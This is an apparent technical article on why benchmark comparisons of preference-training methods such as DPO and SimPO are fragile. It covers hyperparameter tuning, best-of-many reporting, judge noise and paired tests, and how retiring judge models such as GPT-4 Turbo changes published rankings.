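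The decoding settings and the judge must also match, and it is safest for one team to run all the tests. Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 for Llama 3 8B Instruct before any preference training, while Chen and colleagues measured 28.5 for the same model. That 2.5-point difference is larger than AdaDPO's lead over DPO.

### How much the settings matter

Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with five values of $\beta$. Their own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts $\beta$ during training to stop the loss from becoming insensitive to further changes, so for LSC-DPO the table shows only the starting value. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

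| $\beta$ | DPO | LSC-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 15.2 |

DPO's scores span 12.6 points, while seven of the eleven preference methods in the main comparison on the same model scored within 6.1 points of each other, between 16.6 and 22.7. With $\beta = 0.05$, DPO would have dropped from the middle of that group to below CPO, which scored 11.2. A researcher who picked that value without testing others could make almost any new method look like a large improvement over DPO.

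These runs all used the same learning rate. A larger $\beta$ might work better with a different one, so the drop could be smaller if both settings were tuned together.

The best settings also change from model to model. Pan and colleagues found that DPO worked best with $\beta = 0.005$ on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, but with $\beta = 0.05$ on the instruct version. SimPO's settings changed even when the model stayed the same. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and a margin of 1.4 with the PairRM pairs, but $\beta = 10$ and a margin of 3 with the ArmoRM pairs. (SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies an average log-probability, so its values aren't comparable with DPO's.)

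Removing SimPO's margin lowered the score on Mistral 7B base from 21.5 to 16.8, which would have erased almost three quarters of SimPO's lead over DPO. On the instruct version, removing the margin lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

### Tuning every method equally

Equal tuning is harder to define than equal data, because methods have different numbers of settings. In the SimPO experiment, DPO had three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates to try, or 12 combinations. SimPO had two values of $\beta$, six margins and four learning rates, or 48 combinations. A method with more settings may need a larger search, but that also gives it more chances to get a lucky score.

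The range of values tried matters as well as the number. The smallest $\beta$ that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. Pan and colleagues also tried 0.005, which worked best for both of their base models, so Meng and colleagues may have underestimated DPO in the base setup.

Pan and colleagues may in turn have underestimated SimPO. They tuned every method in two stages, first its own settings at a fixed learning rate and then the learning rate for the two best candidates. For SimPO they tried only $\beta = 2.0$ and $\beta = 2.5$, and the larger value worked better on all four models. Their instruct models trained on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, the case for which the SimPO paper used $\beta = 10$. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the obvious next step is to extend the search.

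Some researchers test many settings for their own method but use published settings for its rivals. Qu and colleagues did this in a second experiment, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They tested five to eight values for each of three settings of their own method, LSC-DPO, but took the settings for β-DPO and ε-DPO, two other methods that adjust $\beta$, from the papers that introduced them. Recommended settings are a reasonable starting point, but they may not suit new data, as SimPO's change from 2.5 to 10 shows.

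Other papers reuse published scores. In the SimPER paper, Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline. But all 84 scores in their main table for the starting models and older methods on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench match the SimPO paper to the last decimal. New training runs wouldn't match so exactly, so the scores almost certainly come from the earlier experiment.

Reusing scores means that SimPER's lead over SimPO, which ranges from 0.9 to 5.7 points across the four models, includes any difference in how the two teams ran the test. That difference can be 2.5 points, as with Llama 3 8B Instruct's two scores. Reuse isn't always unfair to the older methods, though, since someone else has already tuned them.

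Copying scores also copies mistakes. For Llama 3 8B base, the SimPO paper's main table and its appendix assign the same three win rates to different methods:

| Method | Main table | Appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| SLiC | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Either the main table or the appendix must have its rows in the wrong order. Xiao and colleagues use the main table's numbers, which put CPO last of their seven methods on AlpacaEval 2 for this model. If the appendix is right, SLiC was last, and the contrast between CPO's low win rate and high IFEval score on Llama 3 is weaker than it looked.

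A good compromise is to download the rival method's trained model and test it alongside the new one. This takes one evaluation and no training, and it removes any difference in decoding or judging. It can't show how the rival method would do with new data or a new starting model, so those cases still need a new search.

### Choosing the best run on the test itself

In most of machine learning, researchers choose settings on a development set and report the score on a separate test set. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have no development sets, so researchers often use the benchmarks themselves for both purposes. Chen and colleagues trained DPO and AdaDPO with every combination of four learning rates and four values of $\beta$, tested all 32 models on the benchmarks, and reported the best result for each method. They call this "standard reporting practice".

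The best of many scores is usually too high, because the winner tends to be a run that was lucky as well as good. Suppose 16 runs are equally good, with a true win rate of 20%, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of 16 such scores is still 20 in expectation, but the expected maximum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 16}] = 20 + 1.77\,\sigma.$$

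Qu and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points for their AlpacaEval 2 scores. With that much noise, the best run would score 21.8 to 22.1 on average, even though no run's true score is above 20. With the 1.8-point errors that Chen and colleagues report, the best score would be inflated by 3.2 points instead of 1.8 to 2.1.

The factor grows slowly with the number of runs. It is 1.63 for 12 runs and 2.23 for 48, so a search four times as large adds only about 0.6 to 0.7 points when $\sigma$ is between 1.0 and 1.2. SimPO's larger search therefore can't explain its lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points over DPO in the original experiment.

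This calculation overstates the inflation in one respect, because the noise isn't independent. Much of a standard error comes from the choice of prompts. If AlpacaEval's 805 instructions happen to suit Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback, they will raise the scores of all 16 runs together, and this doesn't help any run to win. Only the noise that differs between runs matters. If the runs share a fraction $\rho$ of the noise variance, the inflation is

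$$1.77\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the inflation falls to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. It is also smaller if the runs differ in true quality. When scores are as far apart as 19.2 and 6.6, luck has little effect on which value of $\beta$ scores highest. But these standard errors leave out the variation from retraining the model, and including it would increase the inflation.

If both methods get the same number of runs, the inflation raises both scores by a similar amount and mostly cancels in the difference. So extra runs don't explain AdaDPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO, which had 16 runs in the main grid. But a comparison between the best of 16 runs of a new method and a single run of DPO could show a lead that large even if the new method were no better.

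AdaDPO had one extra setting, a ceiling on how much it can increase the weight on the winning answer. Chen and colleagues tested seven ceilings on AlpacaEval 2, with two learning rates for each. The best length-controlled win rate was 44.2 at a ceiling of 2, the value used in the main experiments, but 40.5 at 2.5 and 34.9 at 10. They consider the method robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the drop from 44.2 to 40.5 within that range is about twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO.

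LSC-DPO's lead on Qwen3 also depends on its main setting, a target for the scaled difference between the winner's and the loser's rewards. Qu and colleagues used separate data to narrow the target to between about 0.35 and 0.45, which is more careful than usual for such papers. But the targets in their main results, 0.40 for Llama 3 and 0.35 for Qwen3, are also the ones that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 among the eight values they tested. If they had used 0.40 for both models, LSC-DPO would have scored 18.9 on Qwen3 instead of 22.1, slightly below ε-DPO's 19.4.

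### The best run or the whole grid

Reporting every run is more informative than reporting only the best one. AdaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, but a higher raw win rate in only 9. Nine of 16 is close to the even split expected from two equally good methods.

But the result of a whole-grid comparison depends on which values are in the grid. In the table of $\beta$ values above, LSC-DPO's best score is 3.5 points higher than DPO's. Averaged over all five values, its lead is 7.7 points (18.4 versus 10.6), mainly because DPO scores so low at the larger ones. Nobody who had seen these results would run DPO with $\beta = 0.80$, so the average exaggerates LSC-DPO's advantage for a developer who is able to tune $\beta$.

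A developer who can train a large model only once can't test different settings, so a method that works reasonably well with any setting may be a better choice than one with a slightly higher best score. In that case, the comparison should use the settings the developer would plausibly have picked without testing.

### What happens when other teams repeat the comparison

SimPO and DPO now have enough published comparisons to show how far a result carries over. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

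| Team | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B base | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.4 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B base | 18.2 | 22.0 | +3.8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | +5.3 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM pairs | 40.3 | 44.7 | +4.4 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM pairs | 48.2 | 53.7 | +5.5 |
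| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B base | 10.5 | 13.1 | +2.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B base | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | −2.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | −0.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B base | 19.2 | 19.7 | +0.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B base | 17.2 | 16.8 | −0.4 |

SimPO won all five comparisons run by its creators, but only three of the six run by other teams. Its lead over DPO on Qwen2.5 7B base is too large to dismiss, so SimPO can be clearly better, though not in every setup.

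Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO lost its advantage on instruct models because the winning and losing answers there were closer in length. SimPO's averaging over tokens helps most when the lengths differ. In UltraFeedback's original pairs, the length difference averages 46.5% of the longer answer, compared with 29.6% and 22.4% in the new pairs for the two instruct models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Meng and colleagues also generated new pairs from the starting model, and SimPO still won. The narrow search over SimPO's $\beta$ seems at least as likely a cause.

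*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares existing methods by varying the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Better preference data made the most difference, raising scores by up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares methods related to DPO. Adding a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ setting to ORPO and a similar one-stage method, ASFT, raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 3 and 8 points respectively, which brought both methods level with DPO. Much of the apparent difference between the methods had come from the training stages and the missing setting. Whether the loss compares two answers directly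 or scores each one separately mattered more than its exact formula.

### Development tests and unseen tests

Researchers can avoid tuning on the test benchmark by using another measure to choose runs. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, chose settings by reward accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This needs no judge and keeps AlpacaEval 2 for the final comparison, but reward accuracy can favour the wrong run. When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's margin, reward accuracy kept rising while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell, so choosing by reward accuracy would have led them to set the margin too high.

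A development set of prompts, scored by the same judge as the test, is closer to what the researchers want to measure. They could choose settings on a random half of AlpacaEval's instructions and report the score on the other half. That score would be less precise, because halving the number of prompts increases a standard error of 1.1 points to about 1.6. Writing or collecting a few hundred new prompts for development avoids this problem and keeps results on the full test comparable with those in other papers.

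Tülu 3 applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues used one group of tests, including AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, to choose data and settings. They kept a second group out of development and ran it only after the recipe was final. The second group covered similar skills with different tasks. IFEval-OOD corresponded to IFEval, and HREF, a separate instruction-following benchmark, corresponded to AlpacaEval 2.

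The unseen tests may be harder, so checking whether one method keeps its lead over another on them is more informative than comparing a model's scores on the two groups. For example, GRPO's lead over DPO on IFEval almost disappeared on IFBench.

Once a paper reports results on an unseen test, other teams can tune their methods on it, so a later comparison will need new prompts.

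## Deciding whether a difference exceeds the noise

Two equally good methods will rarely get the same score, even when researchers tune them equally on the same data. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, LSC-DPO scored 22.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO scored 19.7, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. This 3-point difference is evidence that LSC-DPO is better only if it exceeds the variation from other causes, and the standard error covers just some of those causes.

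### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What could have been different | Covered by the printed error or interval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | The benchmark contains other prompts of the same kind | Yes |
| Answers | The model answers the same prompts again | Mostly |
| Verdicts | The same judge reads the same answers again | Mostly |
| Training seed | Developers repeat the training run with different random choices | No |
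| Judge | Another model judges the answers | No |

AlpacaEval computes its standard error from the spread of the verdicts across instructions, according to the PyPI page, and Arena-Hard gets its interval by resampling verdicts. Neither generates new answers, but both pick up most of the randomness in the answers anyway. If a model had a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, its results would still vary from prompt to prompt, and that variation is part of the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of a score on $n$ prompts as

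$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n},$$

where $x$ is the average score the model would get on a prompt if it answered many times, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single answers around that average. In one of Miller's examples, each answer is right or wrong and the prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial. The randomness of answers then accounts for two thirds of the variance, and averaging four answers per prompt halves the total. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help in that example. It removes the randomness but makes the prompts' average scores more extreme, so the total variance stays the same.

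Retraining with a new seed can move a score as much as changing the prompts. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with three seeds per method. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's raw win rate averaged 33.8 (standard deviation 1.4), and that of the paper's own method, GAPO, averaged 38.2 (standard deviation 0.5). At SimPO's standard deviation, two runs that differ only in their seed would typically be about 2 points apart. This estimate is rough because it comes from three runs, and it also includes some randomness from answers and verdicts.

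Judges don't always repeat their verdicts either, even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on the same answers, and 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three and top five in every run. Even so, 4 to 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks have a limited number of prompts.

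Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 results expected from the models' reputations, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held with every judge.

### The simple calculation

If the two AlpacaEval scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{1.1^2+1.1^2}=1.56,$$

and a difference has to exceed $1.96\times1.56\approx3.0$ points to be significant at 95% confidence. LSC-DPO's lead is almost exactly that large.

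Li and colleagues counted two models as separated when their 95% intervals didn't overlap, which is a stricter test. Here the intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 4.3 points, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good.

The standard error in an AlpacaEval table is for the raw win rate, even when it appears next to a length-controlled one. Pang and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 3.43 and a raw win rate of 9.57 for their fine-tuned Llama 3 model, with a standard error of 1.04, which is what the usual formula gives for winning 9.57% of 805 comparisons. For their own method, MixDPO, they list a standard error of 0.92 with a raw win rate of 36.65, but the formula gives 1.70. This takes a minute to check, and a standard error that is too small can make a chance result look significant.

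### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The simple calculation treats the scores as if each model had answered different prompts. In fact both answered the same ones, and a paired test uses this by calculating the difference on each prompt first. Here is an example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
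| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Both models do well on prompt 1 and badly on prompt 4, so each model's scores vary a lot across prompts, but the difference between the two models hardly varies. The standard error of the average difference is 0.23 if we treat the two sets of scores as independent and 0.04 if we pair them by prompt.

Real models agree less closely about which prompts are easy. If their scores on individual prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the paired standard error is

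$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. With two standard errors of 1.1 points:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.56 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 2.6 |
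| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. By this rule of thumb, LSC-DPO's lead would have a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points. But Wang measured this on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, such as programming tasks, so it is better to calculate the paired error directly when the verdicts are available. For length-controlled scores, this means resampling the same instructions for both models, refitting the length regression each time and recording the difference.

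Pairing doesn't make every difference significant. Chen and colleagues report standard errors of 1.8 points for both AdaDPO and DPO, whose length-controlled win rates differ by 1.9 points. That difference would be significant only if the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same prompts were above about 0.85.

With a paired standard error of 1.1 points, a true difference of 2.2 points is just large enough to be significant, but half of all experiments would measure less than that and miss it. To be detected 80% of the time, a true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.1 points here. Detecting a true difference of 1 point that often would take about 7,600 prompts instead of 805.

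All of these tests compare two trained models, while papers usually make claims about methods. If retraining changes each score by 1.4 points, as it did for SimPO, then the gap needed at a correlation of 0.5 rises from 2.2 to

$$1.96\sqrt{1.1^2+1.4^2+1.4^2}=4.4\text{ points}.$$

This figure is slightly too high because it counts some of the randomness in answers twice. Training each model three times and averaging the results would lower the figure to about 3.1. The calculation also ignores any inflation from reporting the best of many runs.

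### Running the same judge again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much a result changes when only the judging changes. GPT-4.1 compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini with the baseline answers by o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Yorke kept the answers fixed, set the temperature to 0 and used a dated version of the judge. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and its two verdicts were averaged to score the prompt as a win, a loss or a tie.

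Three identical runs gave scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. The scores differed by only about a point, but on average 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline, so most of the changes cancelled out. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win to a loss or the reverse, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

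A one-point change can still alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke also scored the three runs of GPT-4.1 mini by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with published results for 27 other models. The model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th, with several neighbours within about two points. The paired 95% interval for the difference between the first two runs is 0.05 to 2.39, which is nominally significant although nothing had changed. Such intervals should give a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty, so one among these three is unlucky but not a cause for concern.

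Yorke then changed the judge's instructions, and in an earlier experiment the judge itself:

| Change | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Describe the prompts as coding tasks | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
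| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18, direction not stated | 38.3% | 19.0 points |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.97 | 35.0% | About 15 points |

Some outcomes would have changed on a rerun even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracted the average rerun rate of the two setups from the share of outcomes that changed between them. Rerunning changed 21.2% of outcomes with the original instructions and 5.6% with the verdict-only instructions, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdict-only instructions also left out the steps of writing an answer and correcting errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

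Gemini's total was almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but their verdicts differed on more than a third of the prompts. A stable total is enough for comparing two models, but not for using individual verdicts as training data. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three examples in the question and the baseline's code passed them all. The judge still scored this as a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini in May, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August.

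These rates are probably higher than usual because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, and because each outcome depends on two verdicts, either of which can change. But papers on training methods often compare close models too. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, and Yorke ran the two substitute judges once each, with somewhat different settings.

If individual verdicts matter, asking the judge for several verdicts on the same pair and taking the majority can help. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models for 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of good answers, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 verdicts to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The order of the answers varied at random, so position bias probably caused some of the disagreement.

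### Why more prompts are not enough

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of the noise comes from the choice of judge. Nine judges rated answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each, producing about 350,000 ratings. A system here is a model with a particular prompt configuration.

In Anand's model, a rating is a sum of effects from the system, the prompt, the judge and their combinations, plus random noise. A hard prompt or a strict judge lowers both systems' ratings equally, so these effects cancel when one system is compared with another. The remaining error variance of a system's average is

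$$\sigma_\delta^2=\frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_{spj}^2}{n_pn_j}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_pn_jn_r}$$

for $n_p$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats. The first term arises because some systems do unusually well on some prompts, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much more some judges favour a particular system than others do. The third term covers combinations of all three, and the last is random noise. The minimum detectable difference at 95% confidence is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$.

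Adding prompts shrinks every term except $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$. If a judge rates bulleted answers higher than other judges do, it will favour a system that writes them, no matter how many prompts are used. Only adding judges can average out this effect.

With one judge and the benchmarks' usual numbers of prompts, the minimum detectable difference on a 0–5 scale was 0.41 points for AlpacaEval 2's prompts, 0.54 for MT-Bench's and 0.61 for Arena-Hard's. It was 1.24 for a set that Anand selected for large differences between systems. Anand then collected gains reported in papers. The 17 on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 after conversion to the 0–5 scale, and all were below the 0.54 minimum. On MT-Bench's own 1–10 scale, the minimum is about 1 point and the median gain about 0.3.

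The MT-Bench floor may be somewhat too high. The nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate of another judge, and they used a general rating prompt. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own prompt and reference answers lowered the floor at 30 prompts from 0.61 to 0.56 points.

Pairwise judging was much more reliable than rating. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o mini's answers on 24 prompts, in both orders. Anand defines reliability as the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the reliability of pairwise judging reached 0.986. The reliability of ratings was between 0.60 and 0.79 with all nine judges, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with the six current ones. Both orders were necessary because a system's win rate was 8.6 points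 higher when its answer came first.

The minimum detectable difference in win rate was 9.8 points with 805 prompts and 10.1 with 500. Of 53 published gains in win rate, 37 were smaller than these minimums. With two judges, the minimums fell to 7.1 and 7.5 points, but 27 of the gains were still smaller.

Reliability can be high despite a high noise floor because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87% and a standard deviation of about 28 points. The judges' preferences for particular systems had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, which is too small to disturb that ranking but larger than many of the gains reported in papers on training methods.

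### Three points or ten?

Anand's floor of about 10 points for AlpacaEval-sized tests is more than three times the 3.0 points from the simple calculation. Nearly all of the difference comes from the judge term. Anand estimates $\sigma_{sj}^2$ at 0.00110, which by itself gives

$$1.96\sqrt{2\times0.00110}=0.092,$$

or 9.2 points, however many prompts the test has. Without that term, Anand's results imply a floor of a little over 3 points for 805 prompts, about the same as the simple calculation.

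The simple calculation, or preferably the paired one, applies to a claim about one judge, for example that GPT-4 Turbo would still prefer LSC-DPO's answers on new prompts. Anand's floor applies to the broader claim that another judge would prefer them too. Papers usually test the narrow claim and then draw the broad conclusion that one method aligns models better than another.

The 10-point figure is still a poor cut-off for comparing two versions of the same model. Anand estimated it from systems as different as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4 mini. Two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data probably have more similar styles, so judges should disagree less about them. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on four judges and, after Anand removed incomplete results, 11 systems and 19 prompts. Anand's other fits to the same experiment, with only one order or without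 the oldest models, give values of $\sigma_{sj}^2$ that put the floor for unlimited prompts between 5 and 13 points. Anand also did not run AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard with their own judges and baselines, so the count of 37 out of 53 applies a floor from one test to gains on others.

It would be better to have several judges compare the two models. If they all favour the same model by similar amounts, a 3-point lead can be convincing. If one judge puts a model 5 points ahead and another puts it 2 points behind, adding more prompts won't show which model is better.

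### What to report

Many papers don't provide enough information for readers to do these calculations. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 and had a language model code a sample, 227 of which compared systems using a judge:

| Information | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
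| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

A caption gives the number of papers as 92, but the percentages are consistent only with 227. A person checked 30 papers without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 88% of the time. They disagreed most about judge versions, which the person found in 73% of those papers and the model in 53%.

Researchers also have to choose what to repeat. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times, while Anand finds that, for a fixed number of ratings, one run with more prompts and judges always gives the smallest error. Repeated runs measure how unstable a judge is, but Ayyagari's own results suggest that they add little precision to a total. For a paper about a training method, it therefore seems better to add training seeds and a second judge, and to rerun the judge once or twice as a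 check. The rerun needs to bypass any cache. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated ratings were cached copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

A paper that claims an improvement should report:

- the difference between the methods, with a paired standard error or interval and the number of prompts;
- the score of every training run, or at least the number of seeds and their standard deviation;
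- the exact judge, its instructions, how it handled the order of the answers, and how much the score changed on a rerun;
- the same comparison with at least one judge from another company;
- every comparison made, with a correction for their number. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies such corrections and can also estimate in advance how many prompts a test needs;
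- the verdict on each prompt, so that other researchers can run a paired test against their own models.

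## What happens when the judge model changes

A score from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench depends on exactly which model judges the answers. If a company withdraws that model, researchers can't add new methods to the old tables and have to start again with another judge. In October 2026, Qu and colleagues re-ran Arena-Hard with a new judge on the models that Meng and colleagues had released with the SimPO paper. Preference training had greatly raised those models' scores in 2024, but with the new judge, every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it started from.

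### Judges with an expiry date

OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The page also lists the model under 23 October, but a developer wrote in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that it was already unavailable in March. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but warns that preview versions, like this one, may get only two weeks.

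Newer judges are going the same way:

| Model | Use as a judge | Shutdown date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | MT-Bench, for anyone who selects "gpt-4" | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, and the rescoring by Qu and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | One of two judges used by Najafi and Fyshe | 14 January 2027 |

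OpenAI had recommended GPT-4.1 as a replacement for the older models. A team that switched to it in March 2026 will get less than ten months of use from it. Losing a baseline model matters much less, because the benchmarks store its answers. GPT-4-0314 also shut down in March, but Arena-Hard v0.1 can still use its stored answers.

A judge can also change without anyone noticing. Make, an automation service, announced in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send requests for the retired models to GPT-4.1, although the menu may still show the old name. A script that records only the requested name would then attribute GPT-4.1's verdicts to a retired model such as GPT-4 Turbo.

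### The rescoring of SimPO's models

Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the released Llama 3 8B base models on both versions of Arena-Hard. The second column shows what Meng and colleagues had reported:

| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
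| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 2.1 points either side on v0.1 and 0.9 on v2.0, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the reversal. Three other methods also fell below the SFT model. CPO came closest, scoring 22.4 on v0.1 and 7.4 on v2.0.

Most of the change on v0.1 is in the SFT row, where the score is eight times as high as before. The five preference-trained models in the table average 14.5 with GPT-4.1, compared with 16.1 in 2024, and their order is similar. SimPO is still first, and two pairs of neighbours below it have swapped places. CPO's result is also surprising, because in 2024 it scored only 6.9 on the Mistral base model, well below DPO and SimPO, but here it beats both.

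Qu and colleagues conclude only that results from the new setups may not be directly comparable with the original ones. They leave Arena-Hard out of their main results and rely on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. This avoids a misleading comparison with 2024 results. But GPT-4.1 judged both the SFT model and the preference-trained models, so the old judge's retirement doesn't justify ignoring the gap between them. The appendix also gives no Arena-Hard score for their own method, LSC-DPO, so it too might have scored below the SFT model it started from.

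AlpacaEval 2 has the same problem, since its official judge is the same retired model. Qu and colleagues say they followed the official settings, but they don't name the judge or say when they ran the test. Their scores for SFT and DPO are within a point of the SimPO paper's, so they may have used the original judge before it was retired.

### Why the SFT model might have come first

GPT-4.1 may reward different qualities than GPT-4 Turbo does. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, and a more capable judge could detect more of the mistakes in a long, confident answer. If the SFT model's answers are more accurate, it should also do better on mathematics. Qu and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. SFT scored lowest at 49.2, compared with 55.0 for DPO, 53.4 for KTO and 52.5 for SimPO. They had trained these models themselves,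 but SimPO's released models gave very similar results.

GPT-4.1 doesn't always prefer SFT models. When Pang and colleagues used it as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, their Llama 3 model's raw win rate was 9.6% after SFT and 16.8% after DPO. AlpacaEval's prompts are easier and less technical than Arena-Hard's, so GPT-4.1 could still prefer SFT answers on Arena-Hard.

A change in the strength of the verdicts could also move the scores, because Arena-Hard counts a strong preference three times. This could multiply a model's odds of winning by at most 9, if every win went from slight to strong and every loss from strong to slight. The SFT model's odds rose from 0.034 to 0.359, a factor of 10.5, so a change in verdict strength can't explain the whole rise.

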